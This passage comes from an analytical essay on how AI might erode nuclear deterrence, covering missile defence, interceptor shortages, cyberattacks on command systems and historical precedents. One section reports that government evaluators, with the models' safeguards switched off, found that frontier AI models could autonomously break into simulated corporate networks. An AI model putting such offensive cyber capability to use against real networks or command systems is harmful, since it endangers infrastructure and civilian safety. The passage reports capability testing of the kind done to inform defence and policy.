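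The first large Golden Dome tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The harder flight tests of space-based interceptors will not start until 2027. Twelve companies entered a $3.2 billion competition to develop these interceptors. Guetlein said in August that all 12 had passed the first round of ground tests, but Interfax-Ukraine, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and several others from parts of the competition after they failed that round. Both accounts could be true if companies passed one set of tests and failed another.

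Guetlein has also told Congress that space-based interceptors might not be in the final design, as Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reported. Funding is also a problem. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, and the Senate majority leader said in September that a further $18 billion was unlikely to pass.

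Officials mostly want AI to speed up decisions, the role described in Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. In 2025 the US Air Force tested similar software for planning battles, and two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 options for 20 problems in an hour (Collins 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). Such speed is useful for matching many interceptors to many targets, but the test is weak evidence about missile defence because a quickly produced plan still fails if no interceptor is in range.

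China has also started testing interceptors in space. In late October 2026 one of its satellites fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times based on three unnamed people. This was the first publicly known attempt of its kind, and it is unclear whether the projectile hit. A hit would show that China could guide an interceptor into a single missile when it had chosen the time and place, but it would still need thousands of satellites to intercept missiles launched from anywhere on Earth.

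### Missile defence in combat

Shorter-range defences have a much better record. Israel's Iron Dome is said to stop 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it fires at. These rockets are slow and simple. The system saves interceptors by not firing at rockets that will land in open country.

Iran has given Israel's other defences a harder test:

- In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of them. American officials said about half of the ballistic missiles had failed on their own. Several others hit air bases.
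- In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 to 200 ballistic missiles with almost no drones. Analysts later counted more than 30 impacts at one air base in satellite images. Israel may have let some fall where it expected little damage.
- In the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel said it had intercepted about 86 per cent of Iran's ballistic missiles.

The Israeli percentages are official claims, and they depend on whether the count includes missiles that broke down or were heading for empty land. A rate of 86 per cent, if accurate, is impressive for a conventional war. But a defence with an independent 86 per cent chance of stopping each of 20 nuclear missiles would stop all 20 only about 5 per cent of the time.

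Ukraine's results vary even more with the type of weapon. On the night of 7 September 2025 Russia launched 810 drones and 13 missiles. Ukraine's air force said it had shot down or jammed 747 of the drones (92 per cent) but only four of the missiles. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Ukraine's success rate against ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September, after Russia apparently changed the missiles to manoeuvre just before impact. Ukraine also had few Patriots, the American-made system it relies on against ballistic missiles, so the manoeuvres may not explain all of the fall. AI might help a defender update its software faster after an enemy changes its missiles in this way.

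Air defence works better against aircraft because an air force needs to reuse them. If defenders shoot down 5 per cent of aircraft on each mission, only about 36 per cent will survive 20 missions. Few air forces could sustain such losses for long. In Ukraine, Russian pilots have mostly released glide bombs from behind their own lines. A nuclear bomber needs to get through only once, so a loss rate that would ground an air force in a long war would barely weaken a nuclear strike.

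Cruise missiles are slower than ballistic ones but fly low, where the curve of the Earth hides them from ground radar. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* found that existing technology could defend the contiguous United States for $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years. The defender would have very little time to tell a missile from the many civilian aircraft in the sky. AI could speed that up, but the defender would still need radars in the air or in space to detect the missile early enough.

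### Running out of interceptors

In a long war, a defence can fail because it runs out of interceptors. American officials told reporters that US crews fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors to protect Israel in June 2025, perhaps a quarter of the American stock. THAAD interceptors stop ballistic missiles late in their flight and cost about $13 million each. Their makers were then delivering about a dozen a year.

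The Pentagon wants many more interceptors. For 2027 it requested $11.4 billion for THAAD and $12.2 billion for the most advanced Patriot interceptor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program*. At roughly $4 million each, the Patriot request would pay for about 3,000 interceptors, while Lockheed Martin built about 620 in 2025. AI might redesign parts or find delays in the supply chain, but manufacturers would still have to build the factories and rocket motors.

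Cheap drones make the shortage worse. Russia's Shahed-type attack drones cost an estimated $20,000 to $50,000 each. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each of the 810 drones would have cost Ukraine more than $3 billion in one night and used more than a year's interceptor production.

Ukraine therefore uses guns, jamming and small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. A pilot usually flies the interceptor by video, and on some models AI takes over for the last few hundred metres. If each kill took five interceptors at $3,000 apiece, destroying an attack drone would cost $15,000, which is less than the attack drone costs. AI could help further by letting one person control many interceptors. But the interceptors fly at only a few hundred kilometres an hour, so many of them cannot catch faster jet-powered attack drones, and none can catch a ballistic missile.

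Lasers are cheaper still to fire, because each shot uses a few dollars' worth of electricity. Israel says it shot down Hizballah drones with lasers in 2024, and its forces received a 100-kilowatt laser, Iron Beam, at the end of 2025. A laser must stay on one target for several seconds. At five seconds per drone, one laser could destroy only 24 in two minutes, so a large enough swarm would get past it. AI can choose targets and hold the beam steady, but it cannot stop cloud and dust from weakening the beam.

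A laser of this size could not destroy warheads in space. Even with a perfect one-metre mirror, its beam would be more than two metres wide at 1,000 km and would deliver about 16 times the intensity of sunlight. Warheads are built to survive the far greater heat of re-entry.

### What would make a nuclear defence work

The success of air defences in Israel or Ukraine does not show that a defence could stop a large nuclear attack. In a conventional war, the defender can let some weapons through, repair the damage and adjust its tactics the next day. In a nuclear war, the defender might face hundreds of warheads within an hour, along with decoys, which few of the missiles fired in Israel or Ukraine carried. The attacker could also aim its first warheads at the defender's radars.

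Pimpale accepts that no defence is likely to stop an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal, but he thinks one built over three to five years could stop the few dozen warheads that might survive a first strike. The leakage formula supports this claim as long as interceptors are cheap and fail independently of one another.

Pimpale considers it highly likely that better ground-based interceptors could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. If each shot had a 55 per cent chance of success, a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 320 warheads would require 11 shots at each, or 3,520 kill vehicles. If each rocket carried 20 kill vehicles, 176 rockets would be enough. They would cost about $12 billion at the current price of $70 million each, or about $530 million at the $3 million each that he expects with AI.

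If each warhead came with nine good decoys, the defender would need ten times as many rockets. Those 1,760 rockets would cost $123 billion at today's price or about $5 billion at Pimpale's. Putting each in its own $21 million silo would add $37 billion. Pimpale suggests having several rockets share a site, since AI would do little to make digging and concrete cheaper.

If Pimpale is right about prices, a rich state could afford that, so decoys would not defeat the defence by numbers alone. They could still defeat it if the kill vehicles all made the same mistake. A defender could reduce that risk by using several kill vehicle designs and adding interceptors in orbit, which attack missiles before they release their decoys. But the defender could not test this combination against the rival's real decoys until the rival fired them.

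## Disabling the command system

Interceptors would have far fewer weapons to stop if the rival never managed to order a launch. An attack on the rival's command system could try to delay the order until the attacker's first warheads land, or to block it entirely. Delaying it by a few minutes is easier, and would be enough in some versions of a disarming strike.

### From warning to launch

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American command system has more than 150 parts. It includes satellites and radars to detect missiles, as well as sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Command centres in bunkers, on vehicles and on aircraft connect the country's leaders to its forces.

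To launch on warning, a state must detect an attack and fire its own missiles before the attacking warheads land. Governments keep the real timings secret, so the table gives a plausible breakdown for silo missiles. Its first four steps total fifteen minutes, the minimum Pimpale thinks a rival's leaders would need. The last two steps are consistent with public descriptions of American silo crews, who can fire within minutes of an order.

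| Step | Minutes taken | Minutes since the attacker fired |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the exhaust | 1 | 1 |
| Duty officers check that the warning is real | 3 | 4 |
| Aides reach the leader and explain the options | 4 | 8 |
| The leader decides | 7 | 15 |
| The order goes out and crews confirm it is genuine | 2 | 17 |
| Crews fire the missiles | 2 | 19 |

A land-based missile with a 30-minute flight would hit the silos 11 minutes after the rival's missiles had left them, so the attacker would have to delay the launch by more than 11 minutes to destroy them on the ground. A missile from a submarine near the rival's coast would arrive in ten minutes, while the leader was still deciding, so the attacker would need no delay. But if the attacker had too few submarines in position and used both kinds of missile, the submarine missiles would explode first and remove any doubt that the attack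 was real. The rival would then have about 20 minutes to fire whatever was left.

A short delay in launch orders would help an attacker most against a state such as Russia, which relies heavily on land-based missiles. It would gain an attacker almost nothing against Britain, because Britain's nuclear missiles are at sea and could still be launched later.

The United States and Russia both keep missiles ready to launch on warning, but neither has promised to launch on warning, and no state has ever done so. Leaders have good reason to hesitate, because warning systems have given false alarms. In 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into them, and officers found that satellites and radars had detected no missiles. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged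 it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger.

### How AI might help the attacker

Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, though he stresses how uncertain this is. AI might help a state get into a rival's networks, disable its early warning or disrupt the transmission of orders. Creating false readings might be enough, without shutting anything down. If they made the duty officers spend another 12 minutes checking, the missiles in the example would still be in their silos when the warheads arrived. But false readings could also convince the rival that it was under attack and cause the launch the attacker wanted to prevent.

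AI-guided weapons might also destroy or blind warning satellites. Ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before it lands. The remaining steps in the table take 18 minutes, so a rival without satellites would finish them about three minutes after the missile landed. However, if the rival lost several satellites at once, it might treat the loss as a warning and start the process before any missile was launched.

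AI that finds mobile launchers could also help find mobile command posts on land. Airborne posts are harder to find because the curve of the Earth hides an aircraft at an altitude of 10 km from ground radars more than about 400 km away. Radar in orbit avoids this limit, so the protection could weaken if satellites became able to track aircraft continuously.

The rival's use of AI could make its command system harder or easier to disable. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command systems to process more information faster. If software cut the checking step from three minutes to one, an attacker would have to cause two more minutes of delay. But Kimball warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, even though AI systems can sound confident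 when they are wrong. An officer with Petrov's doubts might defer to the software, so an attacker that could fool the software might also fool the officer.

### What AI could do in the tests of 2026

The best public evidence about AI's hacking ability comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs models to break into them.

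AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April the Anthropic model became the first to complete The Last Ones, a test range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of systems that run industrial machinery, although it got stuck before reaching them.

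AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model soon completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its estimate three months earlier. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one. AISI says its trend is not a forecast, and the newest models did so well that its longest tasks could barely measure their ability.

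The early ranges had weak defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder one, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

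These test networks differ from nuclear command networks. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company with valuable research, and no human team was defending it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that he thought the range might be more secure than many real company networks. But nuclear states protect their command networks far better than most companies protect theirs.

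Disabling a command system is also a different task from stealing data. A thief who steals a company's research two days late has still succeeded, but an attacker disabling a command system has to block every important channel at a chosen minute and stay hidden until then. The April tests did not penalize a model for setting off security alerts. They are strong evidence that AI can quickly find flaws in ordinary networks and that this ability is growing fast, but weak evidence that it could disable a nuclear command system.

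### Isolation, spare channels and repairs

Nuclear states can keep their command networks separate from the internet so that an outside attacker cannot simply connect to them. This protection is incomplete because people still have to bring in updates and spare parts, and a warning network has to receive signals from its sensors. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection.

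States also build several channels for sending the same order. These use different frequencies and software, and some are not digital. If a state has five independent channels and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one, the attacker has only a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five. Much of that protection disappears if the channels share a flaw. Fetter and Sankaran add that some of the technologies that threaten nuclear forces could also make those forces' communications and attack warning more robust.

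The deepest command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and Lalwani said they could survive even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI does not help much against them, because the difficulty is destroying them, not finding them. But a bunker protects leaders only if they are inside when the attack begins, and they also need working communications to the surface. Neither is certain in a surprise attack in peacetime.

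AI can also help defenders find flaws, and they know their own network far better than an attacker does. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends using AI to watch for attacks and repair weaknesses before anyone can exploit them. But the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favour attackers in the near term. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, but that would be difficult in a nuclear command system, where a hurried repair could block an order or cause a false alarm.

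### Retaliation without the leader

Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter and finds the prime minister's orders. An attacker cannot know whether those orders are to retaliate. An attacker that blocked London's messages without destroying Britain might leave the commander unsure what had happened. This could delay retaliation, but the submarine would still have its missiles.

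During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to send orders even if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy described it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected signs that the leadership had been destroyed. Some former Soviet officers say instead that the system passed the decision to a small crew in a deep bunker. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its present design is secret. An attacker could try to disable Perimeter as well, but it was designed to work even after an attack on the command system.

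### Why the attacker only gains time

Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack on a command system would mainly give the attacker time to complete a disarming strike. An attacker that blocked every order for six hours could photograph the rival's silos and garrisons, see what its first missiles had missed, and fire several more rounds. If the rival's mobile launchers were still in their garrisons waiting for orders, the delay could allow the attacker to destroy them.

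A submarine the attacker had not found would be just as dangerous after the six hours as before. It can stay at sea for months, so the rival would have time to send the order by another route. Cutting communications therefore helps most against weapons the attacker can already locate.

### When the rival discovers an intrusion

An attacker would probably need to break into a well-protected network long before the day of the strike, and keeping that access risks discovery. If the defender had a 2 per cent chance each month of noticing an intruder in one network, the intruder would stay hidden for two years about 62 per cent of the time. If the defender had spare channels and the attacker had to stay hidden in five such networks, it would succeed about 9 per cent of the time. The 2 per cent rate is invented and the calculation treats the networks as independent, but it suggests that spare channels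 also give the defender more chances to catch the attacker.

Discovery could also be dangerous. An intruder who can read messages on a command network may also be able to block them, so the rival cannot easily tell spying from preparation for a strike. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows for nuclear use in response to actions that would disrupt its ability to respond with nuclear weapons. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2018 said that the United States might use nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its command or warning systems.

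A rival that found an intrusion in its command system during a calm period would probably remove it, repair the flaw and look for others. During a crisis, the rival might assume that an attack was about to begin. Even an intrusion meant only for spying could then push its leaders towards launching while they still could.

### Canopy Wing

In the early 1980s, the United States may have developed a way to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those controlling strategic nuclear forces. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe an alleged electronic warfare programme for this purpose, called Canopy Wing. They think the United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the flaws the programme exploited fairly easily once it knew about them.

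East German intelligence learned of Canopy Wing from Americans spying for East Germany. Histories of the case usually name James Hall, an army signals-intelligence specialist whom a US court convicted in 1989. The public account of what the programme could do rests on East German sources, so it is better evidence of what East Germany believed than of what would have worked in a war.

The Soviet reaction is even less certain. Green and Long write only that the Soviet Union "may have" fixed the weaknesses in its strategic forces in the mid-1980s. Fixing them would have been sensible, but that the Soviets did so is an inference.

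Soviet fear of an attack on its leaders is much better documented. From 1981 to 1989 the KGB and its East German partner ran Project RYaN, which looked for signs of a Western nuclear first strike. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes the project as partly a response to the perceived threat of a surprise "decapitation" strike. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records talks between the two services about the project that August. News of Canopy Wing would have fitted this fear, but any claim that it caused RYaN or made the Soviet Union more likely to launch early would be a guess.

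If the Soviet Union did make the repairs, the United States may not have known. Hall was not arrested until 1988, so for several years American planners could have been counting on a method that no longer worked.

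## What the discovering state could do with it

If an AI developer or a military laboratory reports a method that would find nearly all of a rival's missiles, or stop the orders to fire them, its country's leaders must first decide whether to believe the report. How much proof they need depends on what they plan to do, since evidence that justifies buying a new sensor may be far too weak to justify starting a nuclear war.

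### Deciding whether to believe it

Lalwani raised the question of a president who is told that an AI has found every Chinese nuclear weapon. She told 80,000 Hours that nobody could be certain of the weapons' positions without being equally certain that no countermeasure had fooled the AI.

A president could ask for the AI's list of launchers to be checked. Suppose the AI lists 100 launchers, and spies and aircraft check 50 of the positions and find no mistakes. This shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 6 per cent, so about three of the other 50 positions could still be wrong. The launchers that spies can check are probably also the easiest to find, and checking the list would not reveal any launchers missing from it.

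Leaders have doubted much better evidence than this. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from the air. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, recounts that some senior American officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their monopoly had ended. Further intelligence convinced them. But the end of the monopoly was unwelcome news, and a president might be too quick to believe a report that a rival was defenceless.

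For their OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures. None of the interviewees quoted discusses a disarming discovery, but several describe how leaders respond to AI in general. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee said that leaders had enough information but lacked "visceral belief", which the paper suggests they would gain by using the technology themselves. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said AI's military effect would depend mostly on how well armed forces absorbed it.

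These remarks suggest that a true report might be met with disbelief and delay. But a president who had seen an AI solve famous mathematical problems might make the opposite mistake and trust its list of enemy launchers, even though nobody can check the whole list the way mathematicians check a proof, line by line.

Secrecy would leave few people able to find errors. Green and Long write that only a handful of very busy American officials can see the restricted programmes of both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Players in classified war games often have to trust that a secret weapon works, and one organiser called these weapons "magic pixie dust".

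### Testing it on one's own forces

The armed services would want to know early whether the same method worked against them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use AI to find American forces because those forces follow patterns.

The risk to the United States from a rival copying its method depends on what the method finds. A method for finding mobile launchers would help the rival little against the United States, but one for finding submarines would threaten more than half of deployed US warheads. Russia would have more to lose than the United States if a rival copied a method for finding mobile launchers.

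The US Navy's SSBN Security Program has long studied how an enemy might detect the Navy's missile submarines (SSBNs). The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University does much of the technical work, and the results are secret. Such a programme would be a natural place to test a new detection method, by having the AI try to find a submarine on a normal patrol.

American submarines are generally quieter than Russian and Chinese ones, so finding them would be a good sign that the method worked. It would be weaker evidence that the method could find a Russian submarine under ice, or one surrounded by decoys the AI had never encountered. The Navy would also learn from a successful test that its own submarines would be in danger if anyone else made the discovery.

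The armed services would also consider their own budgets and roles. In the early Cold War the Air Force gained most from the atomic bomb, because its Strategic Air Command bombers were the United States' main striking force, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes. In 1949 the defence secretary cancelled the Navy's planned giant aircraft carrier, and admirals responded by criticising the Air Force's newest bomber and nuclear strategy before Congress. The Navy became more enthusiastic about nuclear weapons once it had missile submarines.

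A method for finding submarines could start a similar dispute. Naval officers would know the most about whether it worked, but they would have a strong reason to doubt it, because it would make their most important ships less valuable. Air Force officers might be too ready to believe it, because it would make their own weapons more valuable by comparison. Lalwani recommended that, however fast AI develops, governments review their nuclear systems for weaknesses it could exploit. Reviewers from outside the services would have less at stake, but they would need access to the relevant secrets.

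### Attack

Leaders would be most tempted to attack if they trusted the method, thought the rival would soon remove the weakness and expected a war anyway. In a conventional war already under way, they would probably use the method at once, since it would not have to work perfectly, but a nuclear attack in peacetime is a much bigger decision.

The nearest precedent is the American atomic monopoly, which Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Some prominent people argued that the United States should use the monopoly while it lasted. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill, then out of office, among those who reasoned that Stalin's Soviet Union warranted a preventive war, just as Hitler's Germany had.

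Historians disagree about what Russell wanted. Perkins writes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* concludes that he wanted to threaten war on certain conditions to prevent one. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a government that makes such a threat must be ready to carry it out if the other side refuses.

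The idea also had supporters inside the government. Gentile finds that it influenced American military planning after the war, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first offended a powerful national ideal. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes this moral aversion as probably the main reason the United States did not attack. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan, who expected Stalin to take fewer risks than Hitler. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not want another war and did not think the public would tolerate such an attack. They may also have felt little urgency. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes the United States as the undisputed world power of the period, while the Soviet Union was still rebuilding.

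The United States also faced practical obstacles. It had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

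American restraint is therefore only moderate evidence about what a state would do with a disarming technology. Truman could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, so he gave up less by waiting than such a state would. But he did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, while a modern attacker would risk its own cities if the method failed.

Some of the most open calls for war came after the American atomic monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases if ordered to. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument that the United States should act then because its superiority would never be greater and the Soviet Union might soon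 have a couple of hundred bombs. Gilbert's radio commentary *Preempt or Prevent* describes high-level interest in preventive war as late as 1953. These episodes suggest that the temptation to attack grows as an advantage runs out, although neither Truman nor Eisenhower gave in to it.

The main objection to attacking is that an attack cannot be undone. As Winter-Levy put it, the attacker would be firing hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on a belief that the method works.

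### How much retaliation is acceptable

Few methods would be certain to succeed completely, so leaders would have to decide how much retaliation they could accept. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, took an especially strict view in 1969. He argued that real political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder, whatever strategists calculated.

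Supporters of damage limitation reply that a state may be unable to avoid war, and should then try to lose as few cities as possible. They also think a state's threats are more believable if its enemy thinks the state could limit the damage to itself, which could help prevent a war.

A calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the attacker would still lose two cities if its strike succeeded, and 100 if it failed completely. It would also lose 100 in a full nuclear war later. If leaders count only their own cities, striking now reduces the expected loss only if the percentage chance of a later war is greater than the expected number of cities lost by striking.

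| Chance that the strike fails completely | Expected cities lost by striking now | Chance of a later war at which striking breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 11.8 | About 12% |
| 30% | 31.4 | About 31% |

These figures are invented, and they leave out everyone killed in the rival's country and in countries downwind. But the table shows that damage limitation can justify an attack only if leaders think a later war is fairly likely. They cannot measure that chance, and people who already fear a rival may overestimate it. Bundy would probably have rejected the calculation itself, since it treats the certain loss of two cities as acceptable in order to avoid a war that might never happen.

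The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gives Bundy some support. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that an air strike could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known Soviet missiles in Cuba. American officials thought they had found perhaps 60 per cent of the missiles, so the strike might have destroyed only 54 per cent of the total. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He also had other reasons, including the danger that the Soviet Union would move against Berlin, so the case does not show how he would have responded to a promise of 99 per cent.

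American governments have nonetheless kept planning for damage limitation. According to Pimpale, a secret 1983 government study found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Having a plan gives a president the option in a crisis, though the president may not use it. Pimpale also suggests that authoritarian governments and states already at war may be willing to accept greater losses.

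### Threaten openly

A state could announce its advantage and demand concessions. This would work best if the rival believed the claim, could not fix the weakness quickly and had to give up less than it would lose in a war.

The United States had a chance to use its atomic monopoly this way in 1948, when the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. That July the United States sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, although these could not carry them. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft supplying the city, but the blockade lasted until May 1949. The monopoly may have made Stalin more cautious, but he did not give way quickly.

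The main difficulty is proving to a rival that the technology works. Green and Long point out that a rival is unlikely to believe a state that merely claims it can disable the rival's missiles. A demonstration would be more convincing, but the rival might learn from it how to fix the vulnerability.

A state can avoid part of this difficulty by announcing what it intends to do without explaining how it would do it. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would lead a reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets. The Soviet Union could have drawn this conclusion without learning how well the US Navy could track the submarines. Even a vague threat carries risks, though. The Modern War Institute advises American officials to tone down talk of AI wonder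 weapons because it could intensify an arms race with Russia and China that the United States may no longer have the money or industry to dominate.

A rival that believed the threat might still refuse to comply. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and lost both wars. But in those wars it was trying to decide who governed a country. A disarmed rival might refuse to change its government but agree to a narrower demand, such as withdrawing troops from a neighbour.

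### Conceal it and hold it in reserve

Some weapons work only as long as the enemy does not know about them. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) ask when a state should keep such a weapon secret in peacetime. Revealing it may impress rivals and allies, but it also gives rivals a chance to respond. Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes have good reason to reveal such weapons, although most earlier scholars thought they had little.

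What the discovering state could do with the weapon depends on whether it has a substitute and how well its rival is likely to respond. The table shows cases from Green and Long's 2017 article for two of the combinations of these factors.

| | The rival could counter it easily | The rival would respond slowly or badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner has no substitute** | Conceal it, as with Canopy Wing, the alleged programme against Soviet command systems | Less clear |
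| **The owner has a substitute** | Less clear | Reveal it, as with the radio intercepts of 1983 |

The second case began when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air-defence radio, which let it show that the Soviet government was lying about the attack. The United States had other ways to listen, and new procedures and codes would have been expensive for the Soviet Union. Soviet air-defence forces were also slow to change and powerful enough to resist a major overhaul.

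By this reasoning, a state should probably hide software that finds a rival's mobile launchers in satellite images the state already collects. If the rival learned of the software, it could respond cheaply by moving its launchers more often, and the state might have no other way to find them. But if very fast AI research led the state to expect a better method every few months, it could reveal an old one without losing much.

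States can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union know it had aircraft that were hard to detect by radar, while allegedly feeding it false technical information about them. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter these aircraft. The military affairs website War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as a success for selective disclosure, which can lead a rival to doubt its own weapons and waste money.

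James Holmes of the US Naval War College also recommends this approach, writing in *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) that a state does not have to choose between revealing everything and revealing nothing. But the approach suits stealth aircraft better than submarine tracking. The Soviet Union needed to understand how a stealth aircraft avoided radar in order to detect it, but a navy that learned its submarines were being found could change their routes and deploy decoys without knowing how the enemy was finding them.

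Concealment also has drawbacks. A weapon cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it. Holmes adds that a completely secret weapon may perform badly, or not work at all, because its users have never practised with it in realistic conditions. According to a study carried by The Republic of Agora (2024), revealing a new capability in a crisis could fail or have unintended consequences unless the United States reforms its planning. But the risk that others will copy a revealed technology, discussed in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), is another reason for secrecy.

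### Deploy it as a declared defence

A state cannot hide thousands of interceptors in orbit, but it can say that they are only for protection. This claim is easiest to defend if the state also faces a weaker enemy with a few missiles, and if its main rival has enough weapons to feel safe anyway.

In September 1967, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a missile defence called Sentinel, which he presented mainly as protection against the small force China was expected to build. Many Americans objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors near their cities, and in 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much of the same technology to protect missile silos. The Army completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut down most of it the next year.

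The stated purpose had changed within two years while the equipment stayed much the same. A rival therefore has good reason to judge a defence by what it can do. The main objection to this option is that a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few weapons the rival had left after a first strike, so the rival could reasonably see it as part of a plan to attack. The discovering state could ease this fear by accepting a limit on the number of interceptors, but the rival would want to be able to check that it was keeping to it.

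### Share it or renounce it

Sharing is most attractive when the technology protects its owner without exposing anyone else. Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defence with the Soviet Union rested on that idea. Sharing a method for finding submarines would instead let each side attack the other's submarines, and give each a reason to strike before losing its own. A state that wanted to give up such an advantage would do better to tell its rival about the weakness so that the rival could fix it. But the first state could not then regain the advantage if relations worsened.

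A state could also renounce the technology under an agreement that bound its rivals too. The United States proposed this for atomic weapons in 1946. A group of its advisers had concluded that inspection alone would not work, because it would require a huge number of inspectors and good scientists would not want to do police work. They recommended an international authority that would run all dangerous atomic activities itself. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

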